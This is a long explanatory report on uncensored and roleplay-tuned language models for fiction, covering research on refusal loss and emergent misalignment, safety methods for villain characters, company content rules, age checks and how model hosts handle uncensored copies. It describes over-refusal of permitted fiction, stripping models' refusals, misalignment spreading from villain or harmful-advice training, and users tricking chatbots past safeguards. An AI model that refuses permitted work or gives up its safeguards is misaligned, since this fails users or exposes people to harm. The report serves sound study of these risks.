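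The comparison is fair for facts that are already easy to find, but less fair when the model does the work itself. A swindler only needs a letter that sounds convincing, which language models are very good at writing. Compliance is therefore much closer to a measure of harm for fraud than for poisoning, where the answer also has to be correct.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American research consortium on counterterrorism, worries more about encouragement than about information. In the same report, Hunter describes altered models that give bubbly replies like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb", and imagines the effect on somebody with no other social contact. A search engine doesn't encourage its users in this way. The agreeableness that makes the constable in a roleplay apologise and go home could push a lonely person further in a conversation about a real attack.

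### What people have reported

WNYC gives examples of both criminal and legitimate uses. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI help with scam calls was recommended Weidmann's program. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that unrestricted models also help catch criminals and do cybersecurity research, and Hunter said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

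These are anecdotes, and the man in the chat room may have been boasting. Better evidence is hard to collect because the models run on private computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identifies the difficulty of finding these models on a large scale as the biggest obstacle to research. The same NPR report notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards in place to plan mass violence, so an offender doesn't always need an uncensored model.

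The report doesn't include fiction in its list of legitimate uses. The closest example is several accounts on X that said they had used altered models to generate pornography. The omission matters because police and security companies are easy to identify, so a developer could check who they are and give them a special version, but nobody can vet every novelist and roleplayer. Weidmann opposes such arrangements anyway, arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. If developers can't vet users, they have to find a way for the model to write about a poisoner in a story without giving advice that would help a real one.

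### Are fiction models any safer?

Defenders of fiction models can argue that teaching a model to write dark stories is different from removing its refusals. PaintedFantasy is some evidence for this, since it refused most test requests until someone altered it, but it is only one model in one test. Sokhansanj's study can't settle the question either, because 15 of the 20 modified models have names indicating that their refusals were edited out directly, and none of the names mentions fiction or roleplay.

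Roleplay training can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Meta's Llama-3-8B, each to play a different character, such as Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. The original model refused 98.46% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.78% on average.

Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The copy trained as Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of the harmful requests, and the one trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Gaston, the bully from *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5%. This suggests that a model trained to be Freddy Krueger answers about three in four harmful requests, close to the rate Sokhansanj found for uncensored models, though the two studies used different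 requests. A model trained on a mixture of characters, as most community models are, might refuse much more often.

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 21 villains in the same collection of 95 characters and trained copies of Llama-3-8B on data in which villains supplied between none and half of the dialogue. As the villains' share rose, the models' knowledge of their roles and command of style improved, but their scores on bias and offensiveness got steadily worse. The safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they show that the models became worse at judging offensive remarks, but not that they gave usable instructions for a crime.

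Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on dark fiction with a copy of the same model whose refusals were removed. Researchers would need to give both the same harmful requests, check the answers for accuracy, and have readers compare the villains each one writes.

### Does villainy spread beyond the story?

Training a model on villains might also make it behave badly in general. Researchers have found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four open-weight models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of open-ended questions designed to reveal such behaviour,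 while copies trained on good advice almost never did.

To find the source of the problem, Vetter and colleagues also identified patterns of activity inside the models that could produce the bad behaviour when strengthened. They searched a million web documents for text that set off the same patterns and found many stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power. Training models on those human-written documents did not reliably produce the bad behaviour, but it did appear when they trained models on questions and answers that a language model had made from the same material.

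So the form of the training data matters as well as its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the strength of the effect varies greatly with format. An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that natural human text caused broad misbehaviour only if the model was already slightly misaligned before training or had become slightly incoherent after it.

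A plausible explanation is that a novel shows the model how somebody else writes about a murderer, while a question with a cruel answer shows it how to respond to a user's request. If that is right, training on published crime novels is fairly safe in this respect. Model-written roleplay data, including much of the data behind PaintedFantasy and Wayfarer, may be riskier because it shares some features with the harmful question-and-answer pairs. None of these studies tested ordinary roleplay transcripts, though, and a transcript usually begins with a description that marks the speaker as a character.

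*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a case closer to the one that should worry model makers, training on answers in an evil character's voice. It reports that the trained models kept their general abilities but showed the character's traits even in reply to harmless or barely related prompts. Training on incorrect advice had almost no such effect in that study, which conflicts with the results of Vetter and colleagues and suggests that the details of the training matter a lot.

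But a model can learn a character without adopting much of the character's outlook. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical people such as Darwin, who held beliefs now known to be false. They used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

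| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false beliefs towards "true" | How often the model defended them when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The misaligned model was tested on a different set of statements, and it shifted most on falsehoods about historical atrocities. The comparison suggests that light training mostly changes what a model says in a role, while training that instills the character's values more thoroughly begins to change more than that. But the roles were historical figures and ordinary people of their time, not murderers, so it is not yet known whether light training would have an equally shallow effect if the role were the lighthouse keeper.

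To reduce the risk, makers can mix ordinary material into the training data. In one test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. The makers of Wayfarer and PaintedFantasy mixed in ordinary material, though apparently not for this reason, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helped.

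### Keeping the poisoner and leaving out the poison

Tang and colleagues give an example of how the two could be separated. A player in a roleplaying game asks Batman's enemy the Joker about bombs. In one version the Joker gives detailed instructions, and in the other he talks about his philosophy and why he wants chaos. The second reply is safer, and most readers would probably find it better fiction too.

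Tang and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that villains become risky mainly when the user's question matches the villain's expertise. Asking the Joker about his childhood is fairly safe, but asking him about explosives is not. The trained model first predicts how much weight its reply should give to safety and how much to playing the part, then writes the reply accordingly. Safety gets more weight the more closely the question matches the villain's expertise. They report better safety scores with only a small loss in roleplay.

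Zhao and colleagues change the training instead. They test each reply in a character's training data on two temporary versions of the model, one that plays the character and one that plays it with unsafe instructions. They mark a reply as risky if the unsafe version is more likely to produce it. The model then learns the character from all the replies, but a penalty keeps its predictions on the risky ones close to those of the original model. The method marked about 40% of Freddy Krueger's replies as risky and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

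| Refusal of harmful requests, average of ten characters | Before roleplay training | After ordinary training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 76.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Roleplay scores stayed about the same, so the loss of refusals is largely avoidable. However, those scores measure how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, not whether the safer Freddy Krueger is still frightening. A penalty that holds back his most abrasive lines could well make him less so.

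Jun and colleagues approach the problem from the fiction side. Having found that immoral characters suffer most in their goals and values, they strengthen those parts of the profile while the model writes, without any further training. At each step, the model makes two sets of predictions, one from the full profile and one from a copy without its immoral parts. The difference between the two shows what the immoral parts contribute, and the method adds that difference once more:

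new score = full + (full − cleaned)

These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. Suppose the story has reached "When he saw the body, the keeper felt". With the full profile, the model gives "remorse" a probability of 60% and "nothing" 40%. With the cleaned profile, which leaves out his hatred of his brother, it gives 80% and 20%. The method multiplies each full-profile probability by its ratio to the cleaned-profile one, so "remorse" gets 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 and "nothing" gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 36% and 64%, so "nothing" is now the more likely word. If a profile has no immoral parts, the two predictions agree and the probabilities stay the same. The method is meant to amplify the cruelty that the author wrote down without changing the model's conduct elsewhere.

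In the longer scenes, the score gap between moral and immoral characters fell from 5.89 to 2.22 points on Mistral Small and from 6.00 to 4.50 on Qwen3-8B. On Mistral, about a fifth of that narrowing came from moral characters scoring slightly lower. The gains in fidelity are more impressive: immoral characters rose from 15.78 to 24.38 on Mistral and from 6.39 to 14.38 on Qwen, while moral characters on Mistral lost less than one point. Telling Qwen to stay in character raised its immoral characters' overall score by 0.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the method.

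To check for harm, Jun and colleagues used a safety model from Meta to classify each speech together with the conversation before it. With the remedy, it flagged 0.69% of immoral characters' speeches on Qwen, up from 0.30%, and 0.50% on Mistral, up from 0.22%. Both rates more than doubled but remained low. This suggests that a model can play a much more convincing villain with very little extra dangerous content, and it is the best evidence so far that unlocking a model for fiction can be separated from making it help with real crimes.

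The test was gentle, since models played all the parts and no one was trying to extract anything harmful. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could steer an immoral character towards harmful ends, and that the risk grows as the character becomes more faithful. They judged one speech at a time, so they couldn't detect persuasion that builds up over a long conversation. In ordinary roleplay, the user often writes the profile. With a profile of a bitter old keeper, the method would amplify only bitterness, but a user could write a profile with worse traits.

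*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing safety tuning itself by training a model to have the values of a safe character, using the character's answers to personality and values questionnaires and only a few examples of refusals. Compared with ordinary safety training, this made models harder to manipulate and less likely to refuse harmless questions. Novelists would welcome fewer refusals, but the chosen character is kind, polite and never offends others. A model trained this way might refuse a poisoning scene less often and still make the poisoner too nice. Pang and colleagues measured refusals and general abilities, not how the models write villains, so this effect is unknown.

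All these methods help a maker who wants a safer fiction model, but they do little to stop someone who wants an unsafe one, because that person can retrain the model or leave the protection out. Filtering dangerous knowledge from the original training data may last longer. WNYC mentions early research in which removing material about biological weapons reduced how often a model gave information that could be used for harm. A model that never learned the details has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals, and a thriller about a stolen virus doesn't need those details.

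Filtering suits rare technical knowledge that fiction seldom needs. It won't work for fraud, because fraud relies on persuasion, and a model needs the same skill to write a charming liar. A model that can write a character's letter convincing his brother's widow to sign over her house can also write one to a real widow. The text may be identical in both cases, and it becomes a crime only when someone sends it to defraud a real person.

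## What do the large AI companies allow?

A novelist only needs an uncensored model if the ordinary assistants won't write her scene. The companies behind those assistants publish rules about sex and violence, but she can't fully predict from the rules what she will get, because a company's policy, its model's behaviour and the settings it offers to business customers can all differ.

### Policies, models and settings

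OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit uses including sexual violence, "non-consensual intimate content" and underage sexual or violent roleplay, but do not list erotica about adults. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is stricter. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should not write erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, or extreme gore, except in appropriate contexts such as science, history, news or art.

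A user who asks ChatGPT for an explicit love scene therefore probably breaks no rule, but the model should still decline. Tricking the model into writing the scene does break a rule, because OpenAI forbids users from bypassing its safeguards.

One of OpenAI's own examples suggests that the exception for art doesn't cover all fiction. A user asks for "a steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply keeps the tension between them but leaves out anything explicit. The request was already for fiction, so the exception must require something more, but the rule doesn't explain what. If a novelist has written the explicit scene herself, OpenAI lets the model translate it or correct its grammar, as long as the model adds nothing new. The lighthouse murder should be more readily allowed, because OpenAI restricts gore only when it is extreme. A model that refuses to write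 an ordinary killing in a story is therefore over-refusing by OpenAI's own standard.

Models still refuse requests that company rules allow, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. The Spec usually describes the behaviour OpenAI wants up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also have unintended effects, and it can't cover every situation. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether it comes from a company rule or a model's mistake. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that ChatGPT had ruled out ever allowing explicit content, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised it. The user's confusion is understandable, though chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' plans.

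Businesses that build their own products on a model can change many of its defaults. OpenAI puts its erotica rule at the "system" level, which neither these businesses nor their users can override, so a publisher couldn't build a program for explicit romance on OpenAI's models without breaking that rule. Google has offered developers adjustable filters for Gemini, including one for sexually explicit text, but its written policy still applies when a filter is turned down. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives violence in fiction as an example of what a business customer may ask the model to write.

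### How the rules compare

Apart from OpenAI's, the rules below date from between late 2024 and early 2026. Companies revise such pages often, so some may have changed.

| Company | Explicit sex between fictional adults | Violence and dark themes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in contexts such as art or news | Allowed, with extreme gore limited in the same way |
| Anthropic | Banned, including erotic chat | Allowed in fiction, and businesses can ask for it |
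| Google | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for art | No shocking or gratuitous violence in the Gemini app, even in fiction |
| xAI | Allowed in text | Allowed, including in sexual fiction |
| Meta | Not banned by the terms for its Llama models | Terms ban promoting violence, not writing about it |
| Character.AI | No graphic descriptions of sexual acts | No depiction of self-harm or suicide |

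Most of these companies are much stricter about sex than about murder. xAI is the clear exception, and its trouble came from Grok's images of real people. Meta's row covers models that people download and run themselves, so Meta can do little to enforce its terms.

A company's internal rules may differ from its published policy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage from the standards after Reuters asked about it.

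Independent tests of the assistants have mostly concerned minors. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that Grok was bad at identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material. Its *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "High Risk" because they seemed to be the adult product with some extra safety features. No one appears to have run a comparable test of what dark fiction all six companies' models will write for adults.

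### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to changing its rule on erotica. After it published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and in February 2025 the company included plans for one in a new version. The Decoder reported at the time that the mode would allow some adult content in appropriate contexts.

In an August 2025 podcast, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). But in October he promised erotica for verified adults, starting in December. According to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, he said new systems for detecting distress and harmful material let the company "safely relax" some limits. He compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. The investor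 Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT.

The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the reasons the newspaper gave.

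After training a model to avoid sex, engineers found it harder than they had expected to make it write explicit material reliably. When they used training data with sexual content, the model also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which they struggled to filter out. Hobbyists who train models on erotica presumably have the same problem, but they can release the models anyway and let users decide what to do with them.

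OpenAI's advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The trial by Kirk and colleagues somewhat supports the advisers' fear, though it didn't involve erotica.

Some OpenAI staff questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that the Grok scandal had alarmed the investors. OpenAI also had trouble telling adults from children. The Next Web puts the error rate of its age prediction at about 10%, and Axios at more than 10%.

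Most of this comes from unnamed sources, so it isn't clear which reason mattered most. The Next Web suggests it may have been the investors. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. If the need for research was the main obstacle, better age checks alone won't bring the mode back.

OpenAI's adult-content option for ChatGPT still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI doesn't appear to have launched the option by early December. On 29 October the company published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the rules around five values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new texts "philosophically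 and practically similar", so a major change to the erotica rule is unlikely.

OpenAI is becoming stricter about violence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company announced new safeguards for all users on 30 October, including limits on reconstructing past mass attacks. The limits could hinder a novelist writing about a real massacre, but they shouldn't affect fiction about an invented one.

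### What a 10% error rate means

Age assurance covers any method of checking or estimating whether a user is an adult. OpenAI relies mainly on estimation, and its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use the service. If the model flags a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT restricts content including graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An adult flagged by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

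If a million teenagers use ChatGPT and the reported 10% error rate applies to them, the system would treat 100,000 of them as adults and give them access to an adult mode. The rate for teenagers may not be 10%, because the published figure doesn't separate teenagers mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for teenagers.

Imagine a service with one million teenage users and nine million adults. If it misjudges 10% of all users, it makes one million mistakes, but they could fall in very different places:

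| Type of system | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate for both groups | 100,000 (10%) | 900,000 (10%) |
| Cautious | 20,000 (2%) | 980,000 (10.9%) |
| Lenient | 400,000 (40%) | 600,000 (6.7%) |

All three systems have the same overall error rate, but the lenient one exposes twenty times as many teenagers as the cautious one. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age, which would make its system more like the cautious one. Adults whose age is uncertain then lose access to violent roleplay as well as erotica until they prove their age.

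For some users, a selfie to prove their age is a lot to ask, because it connects their face to an account that holds their stories. The maker of Nomi, a companion chatbot, told reporters that it supports stronger age checks only if they fully preserve users' privacy and anonymity, according to Egypt Independent. Checking an identity document would probably produce fewer mistakes than guessing age from behaviour, but every adult would have to give up more privacy.

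### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI let teenagers use its chatbots for years and restricted their use after a series of lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and emotionally harmful relationship. Families in other states brought similar cases.

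The company first responded with a more restricted model for teenagers, but critics thought this was not enough. According to Egypt Independent, Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory on technology and mental health, called the decision to admit teenagers at all "reckless". Researchers working with her pointed out that a teenager could get past the companies' limits by giving a false birthdate.

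In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, while keeping other features for them, such as guided stories. This goes further than a content filter because it also blocks harmless uses, such as innocent adventures and homework help. The company evidently no longer trusted filters to make long, intimate conversations safe for teenagers. A filter that blocks explicit words doesn't stop a teenager from becoming attached to a chatbot. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits against them. The settlements did not establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

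The ban also doesn't stop teenagers who falsely signed up as adults from using the chatbot, unless the company's own age checks identify them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but has tried to make it safer for them. On 18 August, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users aged 13 to 17. It is the ordinary service with different settings, filters and features, including homework help and alerts to parents. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it or imply that it has feelings. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. A 16-year-old can therefore ask for a story about a battle, but shouldn't be able to roleplay a character fighting in one.

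For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, using accounts registered to teenagers and some registered to 19-year-olds. It gave the product its worst rating, "Unacceptable", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

The product did fairly well on sexual content, as it continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay. Its worst failures involved teenagers in crisis. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to point the user to help in more than one in four of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that it should. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on each, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test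 accounts had been linked for longer.

The most important result for adult fiction is that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI had announced that it would move anyone who stated an age between 13 and 17 to that version. The testers used few accounts, all in the San Francisco area, so the result doesn't give an error rate. But it shows that the system could fail to act on about the clearest evidence of age a user can offer. The result came five months after OpenAI had shelved adult mode, partly because of the same weakness.

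Other findings are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so some of the differences may not be due to the teenage version. Common Sense Media also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complains that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one, and that parents won't be able to tell.

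### Do strict rules push adults to riskier models?

One argument for looser rules is that adults who want erotica will get it elsewhere if ChatGPT refuses. They can go to a smaller service or download an uncensored model, where no one checks for users in distress. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects smaller, more entrepreneurial companies to take the business that OpenAI and its main competitors turn down.

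Some people leave when a service restricts content, as AI Dungeon's players did after its 2021 filter, but OpenRouter's figures suggest that many roleplayers stay with closed models. Many who leave choose more permissive company-run services, such as Grok or NovelAI. Others run a model at home for privacy or to save money, and they might do so even if ChatGPT wrote erotica. No published study seems to have tracked where people go after a refusal.

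The argument against looser rules is that a large company can do a lot of damage with a product that is fairly safe for each user. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. If 2% of them turned on an adult mode, that would be 20 million people, and if one in a thousand of those developed a compulsive habit, 20,000 people would have one. A community of 200,000 people running uncensored models at home would need a rate of 10% to reach the same number.

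The same multiplication applies to benefits, and the 20,000 would not all be new cases. An adult mode could reduce the total harm if most of the 20 million had already been using a less careful service, but it would increase the harm if most had never thought of sexual roleplay until ChatGPT offered it. OpenAI could help find out which is true by testing the mode on a small group of verified adults and asking what they had used before.

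Scale is also a better argument against allowing adult content by default than against offering it as an option. Anyone on X could see what Grok produced, even if they hadn't asked for it. Someone who proves their age and switches on an adult mode has at least chosen to do so. The weak point of such a mode is the age check, and judging by the evidence from 2026, OpenAI had good reason to wait until age checks worked better.

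OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules already permit violence in fiction, so their models should not refuse to write a fictional murder. The companies could keep more novelists on monitored services by training their models to follow those rules.

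## What can hosting sites, app stores and payment companies do?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply to models the companies run themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the companies that store the files, supply the software, rent out access or process the payments can each make an altered, uncensored version harder to get.

### From the maker to the user

A hobbyist might remove the refusals from a 24-billion-parameter model and upload the result to Hugging Face. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the file is about 48 gigabytes, too much for most home graphics cards. A second person, a repackager, shrinks it to roughly 12 gigabytes by storing each parameter in about 4 bits, then uploads the smaller copy from a separate account. The novelist with the lighthouse story can download that copy and run it with a free program such as Ollama, which also has its own library of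 models, or she can pay a monthly fee to a service that runs the model for her.

| Who could intervene | What they can do | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Forbid some uses in the licence | People who ignore the licence at home |
| Model host, such as Hugging Face | Label, hide or delete files and close accounts | Copies on other sites and on home computers |
| Repackager | Decline to convert a model | Other people who convert it |
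| Maker of local software, such as Ollama | Leave a model out of the program's library | Files that users get elsewhere |
| Rented service | Filter requests and close accounts | People who run the model themselves |
| App store | Reject an app or label it as adult | Websites, and programs from outside the store |
| Payment processor or card network | Stop a site from taking cards | Free downloads and other ways of paying |

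Licences work best against companies with something to lose, such as Civitai, a site where people share image models and pay to generate pictures with them. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai withdrew the developer's core models from its own image generator on 30 July, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). People using the same models at home could continue with little risk of anyone noticing.

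A rented service may also depend on a supplier, as AI Dungeon depended on OpenAI. Civitai once rented computing power from OctoML. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML first added a filter against sexually explicit images, then stopped doing business with Civitai after the outlet's investigation.

App stores matter most on phones. Apple's guidelines rule out overtly sexual material, including written descriptions, so a company that sells erotic roleplay will usually offer it through a website. On computers the main game store is Valve's Steam, and developers have few good alternatives. GamesRadar+'s *This has been the most humiliating and surreal experience* reports that in August 2026 a developer pleaded with Valve after Steam labelled his game as pornography, though European raters considered it suitable from age 12. A developer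 whose game Steam had flagged as adult-only describes being "completely at their whim" in GamesRadar+'s *Steam is a monopoly with very few precedents*.

### How many copies are there?

The best count of uncensored models and their copies comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese for terms associated with uncensored models, and collected everything posted by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

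The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious. That is about 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are spread unevenly. One maker's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, or more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies, but the study doesn't give their number.

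At least 1,055 accounts made uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and the largest made 2,905. That account takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Only 24% of makers also repackage, and 10a Labs found no sign that makers and repackagers coordinate.

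Most people who want to run any large model at home need a smaller copy, so repackaging isn't suspicious in itself. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records, describes repackagers and others who adapt models as a new layer between developers and users. In its figures for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, an account that mainly repackages other developers' models for a program for running models at home had 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%.

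10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model.

| Type of application | Number or share |
|---|---|
| General chatbots | 37% |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
| Adult roleplay | 76 |
| Adult storytelling | 16 |

The 92 adult fiction programs make up about 5.6% of the total and averaged only 3.7 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. These figures are a poor measure of how many people write adult fiction, because a novelist doesn't need to publish a program, and one established program such as SillyTavern can serve far more people than dozens of hobby projects.

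The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless applications, so a tool for drafting horror stories would have to be classed as one or the other. Their definition of malicious covers hacking and fraud, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe ordinary erotica. The dataset contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all 266 were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the malicious applications were of other kinds. The researchers don't report how many of them were for adult fiction.

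The main weakness of all these figures is that GPT-5 classified each item once and no person checked a sample. 10a Labs acknowledges that it didn't measure the classifier's error rate. Like Sokhansanj's figures, these count repositories rather than distinct models, and the search didn't cover private collections or other hosts. The large difference between the few repackagers and the many makers would probably remain even if GPT-5 made a fair number of errors. The 25% figure is much less reliable, because it depends on GPT-5's assessment of what a programmer intended.

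### What deleting a model achieves

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, the copies in other people's accounts remain. The novelist may not notice, since she probably downloaded a copy, which would still work even if the site removed every copy it hosts.

After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The account had published 936 copies, about 11% of those in the study. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. The originals were in other people's accounts, so they were unaffected, and anyone with the right software could convert them again. The removal could still have made copies harder to get for a while, because people who relied on that account would have had to find another copy or wait for someone to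 make one.

10a Labs concludes that action against makers does little to reduce supply and that three large repackagers are the main bottleneck. That is true of the present supply, but one of the three made 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 conversions, so closing its account would also remove thousands of ordinary models. Others would probably take over the work, since at least 1,011 accounts already repackage uncensored models.

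Makers also publish new originals faster than before, with about 338 a month since a program that automates the removal of refusals appeared in November 2025, up from about 89. But the number of new applications had begun to rise months before that, as Ollama's library matured. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hartford's Dolphin family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library. Leaving a model out of a popular library may therefore reduce casual use more than deleting the original would, although a determined user could still load the file by hand.

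When Hugging Face removes a model, it could also remove copies of it. Its *Model Cards* guide explains that people who repackage a model can label the copy with the original's name, and that users can search for everything derived from that original. The guide describes this as a convenience, but Hugging Face could use the same records to find labelled copies of a removed model. People who wanted to avoid removal could leave the label out. Comparing digital fingerprints would work less well, because compressing a model changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.

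Users have already moved banned models from one host to another. After Civitai removed image models of real people, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that volunteers calling themselves archivists had uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. The case for removing these models is stronger than the case for removing a model that writes about invented adults, because the image models were easy to misuse against identifiable women. But users would copy either kind to another host after a ban.

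### What the hosts allow

Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, was still in force when the policy archive ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026. The archive's page *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes the policy's bans on any sexual content involving minors and on sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. The quoted passages don't ban fictional sex between adults or removing a model's refusals, but they do restrict content that "glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation". A model trained on crime novels should be safe under that wording, though a moderator who dislikes horror could read it differently. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to act case by case on risks outside its listed categories.

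For lawful adult material, Hugging Face relies mainly on warnings. A model's maker can add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, and visitors then have to click through a message to see the page. In lunarflu's *Add tag not-for-all-audiences (NSFW)*, a staff member asked for this tag on one adult text model instead of deleting the model. The click-through message doesn't check anyone's age, and users can turn it off in their settings.

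If users flag a model as dangerous, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask its maker to restrict access or make it private, or disable it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value and says staff intervene in disputes between users "only when necessary". Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* warns, which suits an argument about a faulty licence much better than a woman's report of a sexual model of herself.

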